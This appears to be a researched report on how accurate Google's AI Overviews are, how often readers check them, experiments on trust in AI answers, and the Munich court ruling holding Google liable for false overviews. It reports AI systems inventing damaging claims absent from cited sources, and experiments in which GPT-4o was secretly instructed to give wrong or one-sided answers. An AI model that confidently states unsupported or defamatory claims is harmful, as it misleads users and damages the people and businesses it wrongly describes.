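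In that experiment, about 7% of the clicks to websites from searches with an overview were on links inside the overview, according to *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026). This is an opinion piece by a critic of Google who has publicly discussed the paper on the experiment with its authors. Agarwal and Sen themselves put the figure at about 8%. At 37 clicks per 100 searches, that is two or three clicks on an overview's links for every 100 times Google showed one.

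Clicks on the ordinary results may have recovered a little. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Click Through Rates Improving For Organic Results With AI Overviews* (2026) reports figures from the marketing agency Seer Interactive, which put the click rate for ordinary results on pages with overviews at 2.4% in February 2026. The agency's figure for July 2025 was 0.57% in one version of its data and 1.8% in another, so the size of the recovery is unclear.

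None of these studies directly measured whether readers check the answers. Stephen Punwasi doubted the overview about Hulk Hogan without clicking anything, because a headline directly below it mentioned Hogan's death. Other people search again, ask someone or already know the answer. Many who do click aren't checking the answer and may just want to read more or buy something.

### What would a click have shown?

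Suppose someone opened every link in 100 typical overviews from Oumi's February sample and read the highlighted passages. If Oumi's judge model was right, that person could have confirmed everything in 39 of them. Another 52 would have given the right answer but contained at least one unsupported claim. The remaining nine would have given the wrong answer.

A reader who rejected every overview with an unsupported claim would therefore throw out 52 right answers to catch at most nine wrong ones. It would make more sense to check only the fact the search was about and ignore the background details.

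When an overview is wrong, how much a click helps depends on the source. Readers who clicked would have found the mistake about Yo-Yo Ma, but would only have had reason to doubt the date for the Bob Marley Museum. When a page contains the same mistake as the overview, clicking makes the reader more confident in a wrong answer.

Few readers open the links in an overview. If people open links in wrong overviews no more often than in right ones, then readers open none of the links in about 97% of the wrong overviews Google shows them. The true figure may be somewhat lower, since an answer that looks odd may attract more clicks.

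### Do people believe what AI tells them?

Experiments on belief suggest that many people accept wrong answers from AI, but the two best documented here didn't use Google's live overviews.

One of them is the source of the phrase "cognitive surrender", which Wharton Executive Education (2026) defines as "the uncritical acceptance of AI’s answers in place of one's own reasoning". In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10.

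In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could ask a chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time.

That number overstates the assistant's influence, because many people would have fallen for the tempting answer anyway. People who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with the assistant got 71.0% right when it had the correct answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% includes puzzles on which people never asked for help. If the assistant affected only the people who consulted it, its wrong advice lowered their success rate by about 27 percentage points. Yet people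 with access to the assistant were more confident in their answers than those who worked alone (77% compared with 65%).

The assistant was wrong half the time, so it isn't much like an AI Overview. Anyone can also check the answers to the puzzles with a little arithmetic, while a person who looks up a founding date needs another source to check it. But overviews usually provide links, and the assistant provided none. It is therefore hard to say whether people would follow wrong overviews more or less often than they followed the assistant.

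Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested a design closer to Google's in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. (Yiwei Xu, the lead researcher, is not the Xu of the Washington University study.) The researchers showed 2,004 American adults an imitation search results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Most of the pages included a 100-word summary labelled "AI Overview". The researchers had instructed GPT-4o to mention only the benefits or only the harms in each summary.

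Every page also had the same 12 search results on its topic: four favourable, four unfavourable and four neutral. The summary added no new information, and the other side of the argument was on the same page. People who saw a summary still leaned about 0.4 points further towards its view on a six-point scale than people who saw none, a small effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

Summaries of the benefits influenced people more if they knew little about the subject or trusted AI more. That is worrying for search, since people mostly look up things they don't know.

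The experiment doesn't show what happens when people can check the answers, because its links had invented addresses and didn't work. It also measured opinions right after a single page view. A person's opinion about raw milk can shift without that person believing a false statement, and it may shift back by the next day.

A more direct test would show people real overviews, some of them wrong, with working links, and record how many noticed the mistakes. Aral and colleagues describe fairly similar experiments with another AI search tool, in which people relied on the tool too much when it was wrong.

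### What is the "double-check" notice worth?

Neither Agarwal and Sen nor the two teams that studied belief tested Google's notice, so its effect on readers is uncertain. It can help only a little at best, because the wording is the same under every overview and doesn't indicate which answers to doubt. At Oumi's 9% error rate, a reader who always followed the notice's advice would check about 11 answers for each mistake and lose much of the time the overviews are supposed to save. A Munich court has also considered how much checking readers can be expected to do.

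Rewards and immediate feedback made people more careful, but they still accepted most of the wrong advice they asked for. In another experiment by Shaw and Nave, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected the assistant's wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other participants.

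Google's users get no such feedback. A tourist who reads that the Marley museum opened in 1987 will probably never learn that the date is wrong. A notice that appeared only when the sources disagreed would at least show readers which answers most need checking.

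## How did critics, publishers and courts respond?

Among critics who accepted Oumi's figures, some thought one wrong answer in ten was intolerable in a product that billions of people see by default, while others thought the overviews were about as good as AI answers currently get. Courts have considered the narrower question of whether Google is responsible for a particular false statement. In May 2026 a Munich court ruled that it was, without relying on Oumi's test.

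### A car that goes out of control

In a post reproduced by Webb, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of generative AI, likened AI-written search answers to a car that veers off at random on one trip in ten. Nobody would buy such a car, even if it drove well on the other 90% of trips. Users can't easily avoid the errors, because a wrong overview usually looks just like a right one.

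The car comparison is weaker when it comes to harm. A car that goes out of control can kill its driver on any trip, while many of the mistakes in Oumi's test were probably wrong dates that would hurt nobody. The comparison fits health questions better, but Oumi didn't test those.

In *Why Google Search AI Overviews Are a "Misinformation Machine"*, the technology commentator Lauren Weinstein (2026) argues that at Google's scale, even a small percentage of errors affects a huge number of people. Weinstein is most worried about partly correct answers, and sees little use in an answer that the reader has to verify.

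Weinstein also suggests that people could once trust Google's ordinary results in a way they can't trust the overviews. This may overstate how reliable those results were, because Weinstein notes in the same post that the linked websites are often wrong, and those websites would have appeared in an ordinary search too.

### As good as the competition

Pratik Verma, one of the experts the Times interviewed, considered Google's answers about as accurate as those of any leading AI system. On this view, a reader who is content to use a chatbot has no special reason to avoid an overview. Google's error rate also fell from 15% to 9% between October and February, and the company has since added newer models to Search.

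That is plausible, but nobody seems to have graded overviews and their main rivals on the same factual questions.

Even if Verma is right, being as good as other AI systems may not be enough. Google users' alternative to an overview is the list of links underneath, and Oumi's test did not compare the overviews with those links.

### Right answers that nobody can confirm

Manos Koukoumidis of Oumi thinks the lack of support from linked sources matters more than the errors. A reader who can't confirm a right answer has to take it on trust, just like a wrong one. If links fully supported every overview, a 9% error rate would be less worrying, because most mistakes would come from a page the reader could check.

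This is a good argument about what links are for. But an ungrounded overview typically had only one or two unsupported claims, so many readers could still have confirmed the fact they wanted.

### Publishers lose the visit either way

Publishers complain instead that Google's system answers questions with facts they paid people to establish, and that fewer readers visit their websites as a result. When an overview is wrong, a publisher whose page had the correct information also loses the visit that would have corrected the mistake.

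PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* quotes a marketing specialist at Havas Media Germany, who said that if Google combines other people's content into its own answer and removes the reason to click, "you cannot argue that you are merely a neutral host provider".

American courts have not helped the publishers so far. The education company Chegg and Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued Google under competition law over how overviews affect their traffic. Judge Amit Mehta ruled for Google in both cases. According to Rao (2026), in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*, the judge noted that the claims rested on an "expectation" rather than an agreement with Google. The result, as MobileSyrup summarizes it in *Judge dismisses antitrust lawsuits over Google AI Overviews* (2026), is that the AI features may hurt websites' traffic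 but don't break antitrust law.

The publishers in these cases would have the same complaint even if every overview were accurate, and perhaps a stronger one, because readers would have less reason to click.

### Who should do the checking?

Few of these people dispute the numbers. Marcus compares overviews with other products, Weinstein with Google's older results and Verma with other AI systems, so they see a score of 91% differently. They also disagree about how much harm a typical mistake does and who should catch it.

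Whether an answer is worth checking depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If each check takes a minute, a reader spends about 11 minutes for each mistake caught. A wrong dose of medicine could easily do enough harm to justify that time, but a wrong founding date for a Colombian town almost never would.

Asking the public to check everything is unrealistic, as Weinstein argues. If overviews appear on 42% of Google's searches, checking each one for a minute would take about four million people working around the clock.

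Olivier Toubia of Columbia Business School puts some of the blame on users. He told Ortiz that companies already disclose that their models make mistakes, but people convince themselves that their own question will fall into the 90% that the system gets right. But at a 9% error rate, someone who reads ten overviews has about a 61% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer, if the errors are independent.

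David Bader, the data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, holds Google responsible. He argues that a company that places its AI answer first is telling people to trust it, and that a small disclaimer doesn't change that. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon calls the placement a "huge liability" and says a separate tab would be slightly better.

Sap's research also suggests how Google and its readers could share the work of checking answers. In one experiment, people saw trivia questions with only the first words of an AI's response. Nearly 90% relied on the AI when those words expressed certainty, while about 90% chose to look up the answer themselves when the words expressed doubt. If an overview had expressed doubt about when the Bob Marley Museum opened, many more readers would probably have checked. This only works if Google's system can identify its doubtful answers.

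### What Google told people about two publishers

The Munich case began with two searches in January 2026. One of the companies involved runs Verlagshaus24, an online shop for the books and magazines of 12 publishing brands. The other, its subsidiary, publishes mainly on technology and history. Someone searched for the shop's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested.

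The German text of the judgment, LG München I (2026), reproduces the overviews. The overview from 20 January began with "Yes" and described Verlagshaus24 as known for dubious business practices. It linked the shop to two other companies and to subscription traps, in which customers unknowingly sign up for paid subscriptions. It also accused the business of changing its name to avoid recognition, demanding money from people who had already paid, and ignoring calls and letters. Under the heading "What you can do", it advised readers not to pay unjustified demands.

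Six days later, another search produced a similar overview with the new accusation that people had received unexpected bills for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls.

Google's system had confused the publishers with other businesses. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning about a different company, and the warning didn't mention the publishers. An affidavit from a publishers' and booksellers' association confirmed that the publishers had no connection to the companies in the overviews.

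The publishers' lawyers complained to Google by email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process a complaint sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February a search still produced much the same accusations. Later overviews warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google attributed this change to a revision through machine learning.

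### Why the court treated the text as Google's own

On 28 May, Munich Regional Court I (2026) barred Google from repeating most of the accusations. The preliminary injunction (case 26 O 869/26) carries a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

The judges had to decide whether Google had made the statements or had only helped people find them. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, had ruled that a search engine normally doesn't have to act on a page it lists until someone reports an obvious violation. The court reasoned that nobody could check every page in advance and that the internet would be unusable without search engines. Google wanted the same protection for AI Overviews.

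The Munich judges refused, because an overview does more than list pages. Google's system had answered the question with a "Yes", organised the accusations under its own headings and added advice. Most importantly, it had made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The judges held Google responsible for what the AI produced because Google had chosen to offer it and only Google could influence its algorithms.

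The reasons for the 2018 rule also did not apply. People can use the internet without overviews because the links already help them find what they need. Google can also check an overview against its sources without contacting the owners of those websites.

The judges were also concerned that victims would have nobody to sue. The publishers couldn't take action against the linked websites, because those websites had never made the accusations. If Google had to remove only obvious falsehoods, a less obvious one could stay up indefinitely.

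It is less clear whether Google is liable before anyone complains. The judges wrote that a duty to check might arise only after a complaint, but they didn't have to settle this because the publishers had complained twice. PPC Land reads the judgment as leaving the question open. The German law firm TCI, in *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, reads it as rejecting the usual rule that a company isn't liable if it removes content after a warning.

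The judges also weighed Google's freedom of expression. They classed "known for dubious business practices" as an opinion, which German law protects even if it is harsh or unfounded. But this opinion rested on a false claim of a link to the other companies. The judges also thought it deserved less protection because it came from an algorithm and didn't express anyone's convictions.

Google had to prove that the damaging factual claims were true. It submitted negative customer reviews, but nobody had verified them, and they complained about poor service, not about people unknowingly taking out subscriptions.

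The court refused to ban two statements about the publishers. One was that they worked with a particular debt collector. The publishers hadn't disproved this, and the judges didn't think it damaging enough to make Google prove it. The other was that they sold subscriptions by dubious means. The court said neither overview contained this statement, which is odd, because the first ended by warning of a "known scheme" that sold subscriptions this way. Perhaps the judges read that warning as describing the scheme and not the publishers.

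### "Users can check"

At the hearing, Google argued that people know they shouldn't blindly trust AI and can use the links to verify an answer. The judges accepted that this might be true but said it didn't excuse a false statement. German press law already protects people from false headlines, even if the article corrects the error, because many people read only the front page. An overview can also be understood on its own, so most people have no reason to look further.

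The judges added that Google's argument undermined its own product, because an overview would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

They also found that the overview contained no hint that it might be unreliable, which is hard to reconcile with the small print under Google's answers. TCI says it is unclear from the judgment whether this notice was there in January. The firm doubts that a line of small grey text at the end would have been enough, and suggests a prominent warning at the top instead. Google could also stop the AI from producing negative statements about companies, but then it couldn't identify a suspicious email as a fraud.

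### Did the court use Oumi's figures?

The German judgment against Google doesn't mention Oumi, The New York Times or any accuracy rate. Press coverage connects the test to the ruling. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) describes the test as background to the ruling, and Bonk's *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (2026) also mentions a recent accuracy study.

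The court had to decide whether particular statements about two companies were lawful, so the overall error rate of AI Overviews didn't affect its decision. The judges gave the most weight to the fact that the overviews contained claims that weren't in the linked pages. Oumi measured something similar, but it counted any such claim, while the court was concerned with false and damaging ones.

### Google's reply and the appeal

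Google told The Decoder that the "overwhelming majority" of overviews provide accurate information, and repeated that people can "dig deeper and verify". *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported on 12 June that the company would appeal. According to TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*, Google told Reuters that the case concerned narrow, specific errors, not the basic operation of AI Overviews. The order is narrow, covering only certain statements about two companies, but the court's reasoning could apply to almost any overview.

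Google had one month to appeal to the higher regional court, and TCI writes that it is not known whether it did. Pfitzer (2026), a German lawyer, discusses the ruling in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, from mid-October, without mentioning any decision on appeal. The injunction is provisional, and full proceedings could still follow. EU rules require other member states to recognise it, but it doesn't apply worldwide.

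### Other lawsuits

Another German court has already relied expressly on the Munich ruling. In August 2026 a doctor learned that AI Mode, Google's chat-style search, was attributing another former professor's criminal conviction to him. Google refused to act when he complained. On 24 September the regional court in Aachen barred Google from repeating the claims. Pfitzer quotes the judges as saying that Google would have found the statements were false if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI.

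Not every claimant has won. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* describes a Frankfurt case from September 2025, in which a group of doctors challenged an overview about penis-enlargement surgery under competition law. They lost because the overview was not false, according to PPC Land, but the court accepted that a false one could be unlawful. In LG Berlin II (2026), a trademark case, a company argued that Google profits when its AI texts lead shoppers to sellers of imitations. The law firm SKW Schwarz says the Berlin judges took a different approach from those in Munich.

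The Federal Court of Justice may soon give some guidance on responsibility for AI output under unfair-competition law. Vetrugno reports in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that a court in Hamm has allowed a case on this issue to be appealed to the Federal Court.

In the United States, the best-known case involves Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, customers cancelled contracts in late 2024 after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued the company. In its complaint, Wolf River says none of the pages Google cited contained the claim, as Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models* reports.

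Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. Google tried to move the case to federal court, but a judge ruled in January 2026 that it had asked too late, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The case went back to state court, and there is no reported verdict.

In July 2026, Google also failed to end a defamation suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The suit concerns false statements by Google's AI, though not necessarily in AI Overviews.

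### Regulators, and changes to Search

European regulators have treated AI Overviews mainly as a competition problem. A publishers' group complained to the European Commission in June 2025 about lost traffic and revenue. PPC Land reports that the Commission has been preparing a fine, partly over whether Google uses overviews to favour its own services. Neither case concerns the answers' accuracy. The EU's AI Act did not help the Munich publishers, because the parts already in force only let people complain to a supervisory authority.

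Bader thinks companies that use AI on this scale should have to pay for independent audits. At present they largely decide what outsiders can test. Ortiz cites a 2024 report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, which found that evaluations of AI models were voluntary and varied in quality.

Google has changed Search several times since April 2026. In May it launched Gemini 3.5, redesigned the search box, made it easier to move from ordinary search into AI Mode, and clarified that its spam rules cover attempts to manipulate AI answers. In November it published its explanation of how it chooses links and brought Gemini 4 Hydrogen into Search. Google may have planned all of this anyway, and the reports of these changes don't attribute any of them to Oumi's test.
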